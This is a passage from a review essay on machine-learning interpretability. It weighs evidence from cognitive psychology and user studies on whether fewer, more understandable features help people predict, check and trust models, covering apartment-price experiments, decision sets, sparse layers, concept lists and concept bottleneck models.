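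People can also sometimes follow a single decision through many interactions. Suppose a bank takes off four points for each missed payment, but only one if the applicant has a guarantor, unless the applicant has been in the job for less than a year. A clerk can work out one person's score by asking about the job, the guarantor and the payments in turn. An auditor judging whether the rule makes sense needs to see how the three features work together for all applicants, which is harder.

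*Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) proposes that memory and reasoning have related limits. The memory limit is on the number of items a person can keep active, and the reasoning limit is on the number of relationships between items. If this is right, designers should worry less about the number of features than about how many of them a reader must relate to one another at once.

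In an additive model with one feature per term, every difference of differences like those in the cake example is zero. The final layers of the 2023 classifier and QPM only add up their features, so Halford's results do not support limiting those layers to five features. The results do support limiting each interaction to three or four features, however many the model uses in total. The pneumonia model, with 46 features, would meet this standard because its only interactions were a few between pairs. The results also fit Rudin's point about seeing how variables interact.

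People who exceed the limit may misunderstand a model without realising it. Halford warns that workers with too many variables to consider may fall back on a simpler version of the task and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure. An auditor might similarly assume that each feature has a fixed effect when the features actually interact.

### Gist and detail

A reader can follow the features without knowing what they mean for a decision. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes two mental representations that people form at the same time. A verbatim representation preserves the details, such as the probability of each amount of rain in each hour of the afternoon. A gist captures the distinction that matters to the person,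 such as "essentially no chance of rain" rather than "some chance". Broniatowski argues that people usually rely on the gist when they decide whether to go to the beach.

He uses this distinction to separate explanation from interpretation. If a car's "check engine" light comes on, an explanation might be that the software detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. In his terms, an interpretable system should give people no more detail than they need to make an important decision and relate that detail to the system's purpose.

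This suggests that shortening a list of features is a poor substitute for explaining what the list means. Ruth's table has only four rows, but she may still not see that her missed payments cancelled out the benefit of her income. A decision based on forty features might have an equally simple gist, perhaps that the applicant already owes about as much as they can repay. A designer can't learn much from the number of features about whether such a gist exists or whether the reader will find it.

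A gist may not be enough for someone who needs to check the model. In Broniatowski's example, an ordinary person sees a negligible chance of rain and goes to the beach, while someone trained in meteorology and data science examines the model, recognises signs of an approaching cold front and makes other plans. A doctor who knew only that the pneumonia model rated a patient "low risk" could not have noticed the problem with asthma. Broniatowski recommends tailoring the output to the user, because people differ in how much detail they want and how well they can draw meaning from it.

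### Preferring an explanation and understanding it

Experiments on which explanations people prefer also give mixed support to the idea that shorter is better. Tania Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, asked people to explain an imaginary alien's two symptoms, either by one disease that caused both or by two diseases that caused one each. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease. When that explanation was less probable, they needed disproportionately strong evidence to give it up. Narayanan and colleagues summarise this work as showing that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable, but it also shows that a preference for simplicity can distort judgements of probability, since people who chose the single disease could then overestimate how common it was.

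Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) found a different pattern in *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*. They collected real explanations from sources such as "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers to difficult questions. Simplicity did not predict which explanations people thought were good, and people preferred those that gave more causes. The researchers suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable, which resembles the idea of a sufficient reason.

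The two results may be compatible. In Lombrozo's problem, one disease already explained everything, so a second added nothing. Everyday events often have several causes, and an explanation that names only one can leave people wondering why that cause was enough. A refused applicant with four moderate problems might find a letter that mentions only the largest unsatisfying for the same reason.

Neither experiment shows that people can understand only simple explanations. Lombrozo's participants could presumably understand that an alien had two diseases, even if they liked that explanation less. A high rating for a detailed explanation also does not show that the reader could use it to predict a new case. A bank could measure satisfaction and understanding separately by sending some applicants a letter with one reason and others a letter with four, then asking how satisfied they were and what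 would have changed the decision.

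## Experiments on whether fewer features help people understand

Several research groups have given people longer and shorter versions of a model or explanation and measured how well people used them. Fewer features usually helped, though often by saving time rather than preventing mistakes. On some tasks, the number of features made no clear difference.

### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a model that predicts apartment prices. The researchers recruited 3,800 people in total through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They preregistered their hypotheses, which means they recorded them before collecting the data.

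Most of the apartments were real ones that had sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015. Participants saw eight features of each: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model was linear, like the one that scored Ruth. One version used only two of the features:

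price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these three numbers and added weights for the remaining six features. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw the model as a black box. This made four groups, which differed only in how the researchers presented the model. For all but one of the test apartments, both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the groups saw identical predictions. In the first two experiments, a fifth group priced the apartments without a model.

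The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments, seeing both the model's price and the real one for each. They then went through 12 new apartments, ten ordinary and two odd. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated what the apartment had sold for.

Guessing the model's prediction is a test of simulatability. On the ordinary apartments, people who could see the two-feature model's weights made the smallest errors, as the researchers had expected. People who could see all eight weights made the largest errors, larger even than those of people who saw no weights. The researchers made this last comparison only after seeing the data, which weakens it as evidence. But the same pattern appeared in the second experiment, in which 750 new participants priced the same apartments with prices and fees divided by ten to match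 typical American homes.

Two weights might help because the arithmetic is simple. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, a participant adds $350,000 to $925,000, subtracts $260,000 and gets $1,015,000. The eight-feature version requires six more multiplications, some with awkward numbers such as a distance of 0.173 miles. People who could not see the weights had to guess from the practice apartments, which apparently worked better than attempting the longer sum.

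These two experiments are good evidence that people find a model easier to predict when it has fewer features, but weaker evidence that eight features are too many to understand. Participants received a flat $2.50, so nobody earned more by doing the sum carefully, and the eight-feature sum is only twice as long as the one in Ruth's table. The eight-feature model also had a confusing weight. The model subtracted money for each extra room, to correct for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers suspect that some participants thought this was a mistake. Some of the difficulty may therefore have come from the meaning of that weight rather than the number of weights.

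A pilot for the third experiment also suggests that people remember a simple model. Participants estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature weights on earlier apartments made initial estimates closer to the model's predictions than anyone else did. The researchers think these participants had learned the value of a bathroom and of a square foot, and were using both to price new apartments.

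### Whether people follow a simple model more closely

The researchers also expected people to stay closer to the predictions of the visible two-feature model than to those of the hidden eight-feature one. This would have improved their estimates of ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than they were. Neither of the first two experiments found a significant difference in how closely people followed the two models, although the first was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $50,000. People in the first experiment reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the gap in confidence was not significant in the second.

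A person may end up close to the model because they followed it or because they already agreed with it. The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, separated the two by asking for an estimate before introducing the model and another afterwards. The researchers then calculated

weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

If somebody first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million, the weight given to the prediction is 0.5. Again, the weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Describing the black box as a human expert made no significant difference either.

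These results are weak evidence of how well people understand a model, since someone who understands it well may have good reasons to depart from its predictions. They are evidence against the common assumption that people will rely more on a model because it is simple enough to understand. A better test of understanding is whether people depart from the model's predictions when those predictions are wrong.

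### Correcting an absurd price

The last two apartments in the first experiment tested this. One was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Since each bathroom added $350,000, both versions of the model priced it at about $1.5 million. People who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than people who saw a black box, even though the weights show exactly where the price comes from. The second experiment had the same result.

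The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and had sold for $649,000. It was the only one for which the two models predicted different prices, about $1.2 million with two features and $1.1 million with eight. People who saw the weights did not stay significantly closer to the model's price than those who did not, but they made larger errors in estimating the sale price. People who had no model made the smallest errors.

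In the third experiment, seeing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting either price. Those participants had already priced every apartment themselves, which may have made them notice the extra bathrooms. To explain the earlier results, the researchers proposed that a display full of numbers may distract people from what is odd about an apartment, and that people who can simulate the model well may get stuck on the high price they have just worked out.

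The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, removed the second possibility by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. It used two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. One had 726 square feet. The other had 350, and the model predicted a price of about $1.1 million for it. Half the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account. Without the warning, people again corrected the prices less if they saw the weights. With it, everyone corrected the prices more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

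Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights overloaded people with information. This may be right, but it supports the case for fewer features less than it seems to. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so any overload came from two weights and a constant. If that was already too much, cutting a model from eight features to two would not solve the problem. In the first experiment, the number of features also had no significant effect on how far people corrected the absurd price.

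Alternatively, the weights may have made the price look justified. Someone who reads that a bathroom is worth $350,000 has a reason to accept a price of $1.5 million, while someone who sees only the price has to judge it by the apartment. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the warning told people what to look at and would help in either case.

The researchers themselves used the weights to find the model's fault. They saw that it put a very high value on extra bathrooms and used this to design the odd apartments. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for mistakes, like the doctors who noticed the asthma problem in the pneumonia model, whereas the participants were trying to price one apartment after another. Showing a model's weights can therefore help an auditor find an error and make other users less likely to notice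 it.

The experiments tested one kind of model on people who were mostly not housing experts. The two-feature groups could also see six features that the model ignored, which may have made the model look too crude to trust. But unlike in most other studies, the predictions were the same for every group, so any difference between the groups came from what people saw and not from how good the model was.

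### Longer rules and new concepts

Some models reach their answers through rules instead of adding up numbers to get a price. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues studied decision sets, which are lists of separate if-then rules. They invented aliens who needed meals or medicines, to stop people from relying on what they already knew. In one example from their longer report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), if an alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny, then it wants either spices or both vegetables and grains.

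Participants did three tasks. They chose something the alien would accept, checked whether a suggested choice was right, and worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would make a right choice wrong or a wrong one right. The researchers asked them to be accurate first and quick second.

Separate experiments varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts, and how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. For example, a bank could define "stretched" as having two missed payments or debts above $20,000, and then write rules for stretched applicants. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. The last two columns give the effect of one step multiplied by the range the researchers tested.

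| What increased | Range | Per step, medicines | Per step, meals | Whole range, medicines | Whole range, meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concepts | 1 to 5 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 24 | 24 |
| Number of rules | 2 to 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9 | 8 |
| Items in each rule's output | 2 to 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 7 | 5 |
| Appearances of each relevant fact | 2 to 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 6 | 3 |

New concepts clearly slowed readers the most. Extra length slowed them less, and the effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence on length is a little uncertain, because the paper's text describes its effect on time as significant only for meals, while the results table suggests it was significant only for medicines. In both cases, though, readers took longer when the explanation was longer.

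None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing more mistakes. This counts against the 2023 claim, since it suggests that people can often cope with more complexity if they take more time. However, ten short rules are not very many, and the participants were unusually capable. The researchers recruited 900 people but kept only 367, mainly because the rest failed the practice questions. The results therefore probably exclude anyone who could not follow rules of this kind.

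The kind of question mattered more than the number of rules. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a changed fact than to choose something for the alien, while adding eight rules slowed them by less than that. They also got fewer of the questions about changed facts right. So a designer who wants refused applicants to know what would have changed the decision might do better to tell them directly than to shorten the rules and leave them to work it out.

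Some models reduce the number of features by combining them into new concepts. If a bank replaces five inputs with one concept, its rules look shorter, but the reader has to learn the concept. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the researchers wrote the full combination into each rule than when they defined it once and then used its name. The researchers had expected the opposite.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that people needed every concept to find the answer, whereas people could skip rules that did not apply in a longer list. The experiment therefore partly compared necessary steps with text that people could ignore. The concepts were also unfamiliar, and each question involved a different alien. A loan officer who used the word "stretched" every day would not have to look it up. Lage and colleagues cite a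 2016 study by Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made a program's output quicker to work out.

### Sparse and dense final layers

These experiments used at most eight features or a few rules, far fewer than an image classifier uses. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) studied a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, like the one in the 2023 classifier. They fitted a sparse final layer that used about 39 features per class. They then asked people on Mechanical Turk to predict what the network would do with this layer and with an ordinary dense one.

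The researchers based each task on one class, such as "quill", but did not tell people which class it was. They showed people five of the features the model used for that class. Each feature appeared as an artificial picture that strongly activated it, along with the feature's weight. People then chose which of three photographs the model would rate as most likely to belong to the class. Each version had 1,000 tasks, and the researchers combined the answers of up to five people on each task.

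People chose correctly in 63.0% of tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer. Guessing would have given 33.3%. When the right answer was a photograph of something else that the model mistook for the class, they chose correctly in 57.3% of tasks with the sparse layer and 30.6% with the dense layer. This suggests that people using the sparse layer were predicting the model's behaviour and not just recognising the object.

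The result is one of the clearest in favour of sparse models, but it does not show that people struggle to take in many features, because everyone saw five. The models differed in how well those five features represented the decision. In another test on the same kind of network, Wong and colleagues kept only the ten features with the largest weights. The dense model's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 29.0%, and the sparse model's fell from 60.0% to 45.8%. If a model spreads its decision over 2,048 features, a person can learn little about what it will do from a small sample, however carefully they study it.

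This supports using sparsity to make short explanations more faithful, which supporters of short explanations also want. It gives less support to a limit based on memory, because people could predict the sparse layer fairly well even though it used about 39 features per class, many more than the 2023 paper's upper limit of five to nine. A defender of that limit could reply that 63% is far from complete understanding and that people might have done better with a five-feature model, which the experiment did not include.

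### Lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, varied how many named concepts people saw in explanations of an image classifier's output. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom", a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and the full explanation has 37 terms. Existing methods choose from hundreds of concepts, and some from more than a thousand.

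The researchers recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk. Some saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts were present in a photograph. The screen added up the scores for four possible scenes as they did so, and they then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. Others saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts. Each person judged ten photographs.

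| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised, of those present | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

People missed more of the concepts when the list was longer. They also hurried, spending about 2.2 seconds on each concept in the shortest list but 1.4 in the longest. Yet the accuracy of their predictions of the model barely changed across the three lists. After people marked the concepts they saw in the photograph, the computer added up the scores, and the scene with the highest score counted as the prediction. The accuracy figures therefore show how much people's mistakes about the photograph mattered, not whether people could weigh 32 concepts themselves.

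Those mistakes mattered a lot at every length. The researchers used only photographs for which a perfect set of marks would have given the right answer, so the shortfall of about 35% came from failures to recognise what was there. Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those present. This fits the 2023 claim's requirement that features be interpretable better than its requirement that they be few, since a familiar name such as "sconce" is not much use to a reader who can't find the object in the picture.

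Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that people can use at most 32 concepts, but neither of the two findings behind this number sets a firm limit. One of them is the fall in recognition, which began well before 32 and so gives no reason to set the limit there. Nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts, so the researchers can't know whether performance would have got much worse.

The researchers also showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts agreed with the model, and asked which they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, with 16 the most popular at 33%, and only 6% chose 64. Some wanted as few concepts as possible, while others accepted more because the explanation was then correct more often. Designers can use these results to judge how many concepts ordinary users may accept, but the researchers acknowledge that someone whose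 job was to find faults in the model might choose differently.

### Measuring the effort of reading

The number of features is a crude measure of how hard a display is to read. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM* (2020), proposed a better one for additive models. Earlier research found that people take longer to read a graph when its line changes direction, so they count the stretches between turning points in each feature's curve. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and counts as three chunks. The total effort is proportional to

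V + αS + βB

where V is the number of stretches in all the curved graphs, S is the number of straight-line graphs, and B is the number of features shown as single bars. The researchers estimated the constants α and β from how long people took to read and memorise displays. Features left out of the display add nothing.

By this measure, a display with more features can be easier to read. Suppose a bar takes half as much effort as one stretch of a curve. Ten curves with three turning points each have 40 stretches and would score 40, while 40 bars would score 20. The age curve in the pneumonia model would count as two chunks, because it changes direction only once, where the risk drops after 100. Under a limit of five features, that curve and a much more jagged one would each count as one feature.

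Abdul and colleagues used the measure to build models that keep and smooth a few informative curves, and turn the other features into bars or remove them. They compared these with fully curved and fully linear models in simulations on four datasets and in a study with 398 people. They report that a mixed display can reduce effort without lowering the model's accuracy, or raise accuracy without adding effort. A bank with twelve relevant features could use such a display instead of dropping seven of them. However, reducing effort does not necessarily improve understanding, and a smoothed curve can hide something important. If a designer had smoothed away the jump at 86 in the pneumonia model, doctors would have had no reason to ask about it.

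A recent measure for image models also includes sparsity as only part of what people need. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then choose a class from those concepts alone. They point out that ordinary accuracy is misleading for concepts because most are absent from any one picture. If five out of 100 concepts are present, a model that marks all 100 as absent is 95% accurate.

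Their measure, also called Clarity, combines the model's accuracy on its main task with two other quantities:

sparsity = 1 − (active concepts / all concepts)

precision = active concepts that are really present / active concepts

A model that activates five concepts out of 100 and gets two of them right has a sparsity of 95% but a precision of only 40%, so its explanation is short but mostly wrong. Panousis and Marcos report that people's trust in the tested models followed Clarity much more closely than it followed standard measures. This suggests that people do not value a list of concepts just because it is short. But people can trust a model without understanding it well enough to predict its decisions.

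### Language models as readers

These experiments are slow, so most test only two or three explanation lengths. Researchers could test many more by giving each explanation to a language model and asking it to predict the output. If the language model succeeded, the explanation would probably contain the necessary information. Its success would not show that a person could find that information, because a language model can process a list of 500 concepts that a person might not have the patience or time to read.

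A language model's failure might be more useful, because it could be a sign that the explanation leaves out something important, although language models also fail at some tasks that people find easy. A model may know which objects usually appear in a bedroom and guess correctly without using the explanation, so researchers would need to test it without the explanation too. Simulated readers are therefore most useful for choosing which explanations to test on people. Researchers cannot use them to find how many features are too many for a person unless their mistakes increase with the explanation's length as people's do.

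### Studies in which more detail helped

Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable, one by Allahyari and Lavesson from 2011 and one that Elomaa presented at a machine learning conference in 1994. Elomaa's paper is about decision trees with a single level, which test only one feature. If a bank used such a tree to approve loans based on income alone, an applicant might reasonably wonder why it ignored their debts. A larger tree could make more sense to that person because it includes the factors they expect. They might still take longer to work out its answer, so these results do not necessarily conflict with the apartment study.

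A 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues fits less well with a strict preference for short explanations. They gave people explanations of a recommender system and varied how sound and how complete the explanations were. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers everything the system does. A letter that tells Ruth only about her missed payments is sound but far from complete. Lage and colleagues summarise the study as finding that completeness was important for building an accurate mental picture of the system.

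The study was qualitative, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how much detail people need. It was also about how people understand a whole system, whereas most results favouring short explanations concern single answers. Having only two weights helps a person predict a single price, but someone who wants to know how a system behaves in general may need the details that a short explanation leaves out, even if they take longer to read.

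The main numerical comparisons are as follows.

| Study | Task | Numbers compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018 | Guess the model's price for an apartment | 2 or 8 features, weights visible or hidden | Size of error | Smallest with 2 visible weights, largest with 8 |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018 | Estimate the real price | 2 visible or 8 hidden | Distance from the model's price | No significant difference |
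| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018 | Price an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom | 2 or 8 features, weights visible or hidden | Correction of the model's price | Less correction with visible weights, except after a prior estimate or a warning |
| Lage and colleagues, 2019 | Apply rules to an alien | 2 to 10 rules | Time and accuracy | About 1 second more per rule, no significant effect on accuracy |
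| Lage and colleagues, 2019 | Apply rules to an alien | 1 to 5 new concepts | Time and accuracy | About 6 seconds more per concept, no significant effect on accuracy |
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Choose the photograph that the model ranks highest | About 39 or 2,048 features per class, with 5 shown | Correct choices | 63.0% with 39, 35.6% with 2,048 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022 | Mark the concepts in a photograph | 8, 16 or 32 concepts | Share of those present that people recognised | 71.7%, 61.0% and 56.8% |
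| Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022 | Predict the model's choice of scene | 8, 16 or 32 concepts | Correct predictions | 64.8%, 63.2% and 63.6% |

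## Whether the features must already mean something to people

The 2023 claim also requires features to be interpretable, however few there are. People can predict an output from features that mean nothing to them, but the other three tests of understanding seem to require features that they understand. In the blended version of Ruth's loan model, a clerk who sees z₁ = 5 and z₂ = −5 can add them and predict a refusal without knowing what either number means. But the clerk can't tell Ruth what to do differently, notice a weight with the wrong sign, or judge whether the bank's reasons are good.

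### What different users need from a feature

In one American child welfare project, social workers used a model with over 400 features to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The model scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the social workers' confusion came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. Yet people had chosen these features by hand and described them in ordinary English. One was "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another was that both parents' dates of birth were missing. This lowered the predicted risk, and one expert could not imagine why it would protect a child.

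Researchers often call a feature interpretable without defining the term. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, and only 30 gave even a brief definition. Drawing on five projects with experts who had no training in machine learning, they propose splitting the term into several properties.

| Property | What it lets a user do | A feature that may lack it |
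|---|---|---|
| Readable | Tell what the name refers to | x12 |
| Human-worded | Read it in the most natural phrasing | "Gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | Reason about it as something in the world | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | See why it should be related to the outcome | Parents' missing dates of birth |
| Trackable | Trace a value back to the original data | An average shown without its readings |
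| Simulatable | Recalculate a value from the original data | "Test grade over time" |

The last example is trackable because it clearly comes from test grades, but it could mean the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

Developers mainly want features that predict well and are in a form the model can use. They might rescale income so that its average is zero, which can improve the model but means nothing to a loan officer. People who use a model to make decisions usually need features in the terms of their own work. People affected by those decisions usually need features they can understand without expertise in machine learning or the subject, since they often have neither. People who check models for fairness may need both the features the model uses and versions that are easier to understand.

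Experts also differ in which features they find useful. Security analysts found the original network logs more useful than the features calculated from them, because they had to look up which websites a suspect computer had contacted. Clinicians wanted to see a patient's pulse over time, not just its average. In online education, though, the most useful features combined many measurements into a familiar idea such as "participation". A designer can't tell which kind a reader needs by looking at the features alone.

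Zytek and colleagues worked mostly with people who made decisions, so they offer less evidence about what someone like Ruth needs. They also note that their list is incomplete. It leaves out, for example, whether a person can act on a feature.

### The clock-drawing test

Doctors often screen for dementia by asking a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven and then copy one showing the same time. They score the drawings with short lists of rules. In *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* (2016), Souillard-Mandar, Davis, Rudin and colleagues tried to improve the scoring with a pen that records its position as the patient draws. They had 453 tests from people with memory disorders, vascular cognitive disorders or Parkinson's disease, and 406 from healthy people.

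The team asked clinicians what would make a model usable and drew three requirements from their guidelines: a small number of simple calculations, a rationale that clinicians could easily understand and explain, and features they could check by eye. Existing scoring systems had 8 to 15 rules on average, each with one or two features, so the team aimed for fewer than 20 features and set a firm limit of ten for its own models.

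To balance these requirements, the team added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

penalty = C₀ × (number of features used) + C₁ × (sum of uⱼ over the features used)

The first part favours short models. In the second, uⱼ is higher for features that depend on other features. For instance, the total time to draw both clocks has a higher uⱼ than the time to draw either one. So if two features are about equally useful, the simpler one should end up in the model. This is only a rough measure of clarity, since it would also penalise familiar combinations such as speed or a debt-to-income ratio.

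One of the resulting models screens for memory disorders with nine yes-or-no features. A patient whose first clock has all the digits in the right order gets 5 points, an hour hand adds 5, and digits in the right places add 1 on the first clock and 4 on the copy. A patient who does all this and makes no mistakes scores 15. If the minute hand on the first clock points to the 10 instead of the 2, the model subtracts 6, leaving a score of 9. The model predicts a memory disorder for any score below 10. A clinician can check each step against the drawings.

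The table compares the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient as more likely to be impaired than a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The "simplest" features are the ones the team expected clinicians to understand and verify most easily.

| Model | Memory disorders | All three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing scoring system, automated | 0.73 | 0.70 |
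| At most ten features, simplest only | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| At most ten features, chosen from all | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| No limit on number, simplest only | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| No limit on number, chosen from all | 0.93 | 0.91 |

For the three conditions together, requiring interpretable features lowered the AUC by 0.08, limiting the number of features also lowered it by 0.08, and applying both restrictions lowered it by 0.17. The comparison is approximate, because the models limited to few features also had to use whole-number weights and the results varied noticeably between test sets.

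Souillard-Mandar and colleagues show that clinicians already work with more rules than the 2023 classifier's five features per class, but they did not test whether clinicians understood the new models better than other models. Their study also shows that familiar words are not always precise. In one widely used system, clinicians judge whether there are slight errors in the placement of the hands, and two clinicians may disagree about what counts as slight. To automate that rule, the team had to replace "slight errors" with limits in degrees, which made the rule less natural to read but easier to apply consistently.

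### Choosing features that people say they understand

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, asked ordinary people which features they understood and used the answers to build a model. One of their two datasets described 7,043 telephone and internet customers, some of whom had switched provider, and the other contained body measurements from 55,692 people, some of whom smoked. Each feature received about 30 ratings on a scale with items such as "I know what this feature measures".

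For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the five most informative features and a second on the five highest-rated of the eight or nine most informative. In the smoking data, the second model used age and weight instead of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine. Both models used height, gender and haemoglobin.

The second model was almost as accurate as the first. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, was 75.3% for the customers and 75.5% for the smokers, compared with 75.4% for the first model in both cases. The limit of five features seems to have reduced accuracy more. A model with all 24 body measurements averaged 83.1%, although the researchers trained it with mostly standard settings and tested it on different splits of the data.

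They then showed people short written explanations from both models. In one, a customer was likely to leave because of a monthly contract, a fibre optic connection, a lack of technical support and above-average monthly charges. After exclusions, 59 people rated explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50. The explanations with more understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the customers and 0.08 points higher for the smokers, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw both explanations side by side and chose the one they understood better. They chose the one with more understandable features in 185 of 300 choices for the customers and 200 of 300 for the smokers, significantly more often than chance.

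Rossberg and colleagues say the ratings may have missed a difference because the samples were small, the models shared several features, and nobody had validated the rating scale. They also note that they measured what people thought they understood, not what people could do with the explanations.

People using the scale to rate features also judged whether each one was important, whether the model should use it and whether using it was fair, so a high score may partly reflect approval. A feature can also be familiar without making the decision any clearer. People know what height is, but few could say why it should help to predict smoking. In Zytek and colleagues' terms, height is understandable but may not be meaningful for that prediction.

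### When a label promises too much

A feature with a familiar name can also have an unfamiliar quantity as its value. *xMICD* (Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues, 2026) turns a patient's diagnoses into features named after recognisable groups of diseases. For each diagnosis, the method calculates its similarity to every group and rescales the results so that the closest group gets 1 and the furthest gets 0. Each feature's value is the highest score its group receives from any of the patient's diagnoses.

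Suppose a patient has one diagnosis, whose similarities to three groups are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The patient's features are 1, 0.83 and 0. A second patient's diagnosis fits all three groups less well, with similarities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.2, but gives the same features. Each value shows only how a group compares with the others for at least one of the patient's diagnoses. If the second group is heart disease, a doctor might mistake 0.83 for a high probability of heart disease or a sign of a severe case, which Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn against.

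Concept bottleneck models carry a similar risk. They calculate an answer in two steps:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

Here x is the input, such as a photograph, c is a list of scores for named concepts, and y is the answer. The first step usually learns from examples that people have labelled with the concepts. Because the second step uses only c, someone who notices a wrong score can correct it and see how the answer changes. But the scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call leakage, so the model can be harder to check than it looks.

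Here is an invented example. A model has to distinguish two species of bird, neither of which has a needle-shaped bill. Its score for "needle-shaped bill" is 0.01 for the first species and 0.02 for the second. As a statement about the bill, both scores are nearly perfect, so training on the concept labels does little to discourage the difference. But suppose the second step calculates

1,000 × (score − 0.015)

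and chooses the second species if the result is positive. The results are −5 and +5, so the model gets both species right. It may have recognised them by their wings, but the explanation says that the decision rested on the bill.

The label would also mislead someone who tried to correct the score. A birdwatcher who sees that the second species plainly has no needle-shaped bill would change its score from 0.02 to 0. This accurate correction changes the result to −15, which makes the model give the wrong answer.

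Rounding every score to yes or no would stop this leak, and the model could then no longer tell the two species apart. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that learned concept scores carry such extra information, and that the obvious remedies don't fully remove it.

What a network calculates for a named concept may not match what its users understand by the name. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) addresses this problem by defining each concept as a list of items that a user has approved. The concept is present if any item on the list appears. In medical records, a doctor might accept a diagnosis of generalised anxiety as a sign of "anxiety" but reject insomnia, even if including insomnia would improve the predictions. The doctor can then read the definition instead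 of trusting the name. Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method with simulated feedback, so it is not yet known how well it works with real doctors.

Designers can also let a network supply its own concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) point out that a list written in advance assumes the network has learned the concepts on it. Their method finds recurring patterns in the network's internal activity and uses only some of them for each image. On ImageNet it used an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts per photograph and was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the original network. For birds it used about 81 out of 200. These concepts have numbers instead of names, so a reader still has to learn what each one detects. When the researchers removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the match with concept 1985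 fell sharply, which suggests that this concept detects the blade.

### Prototypes and similarity

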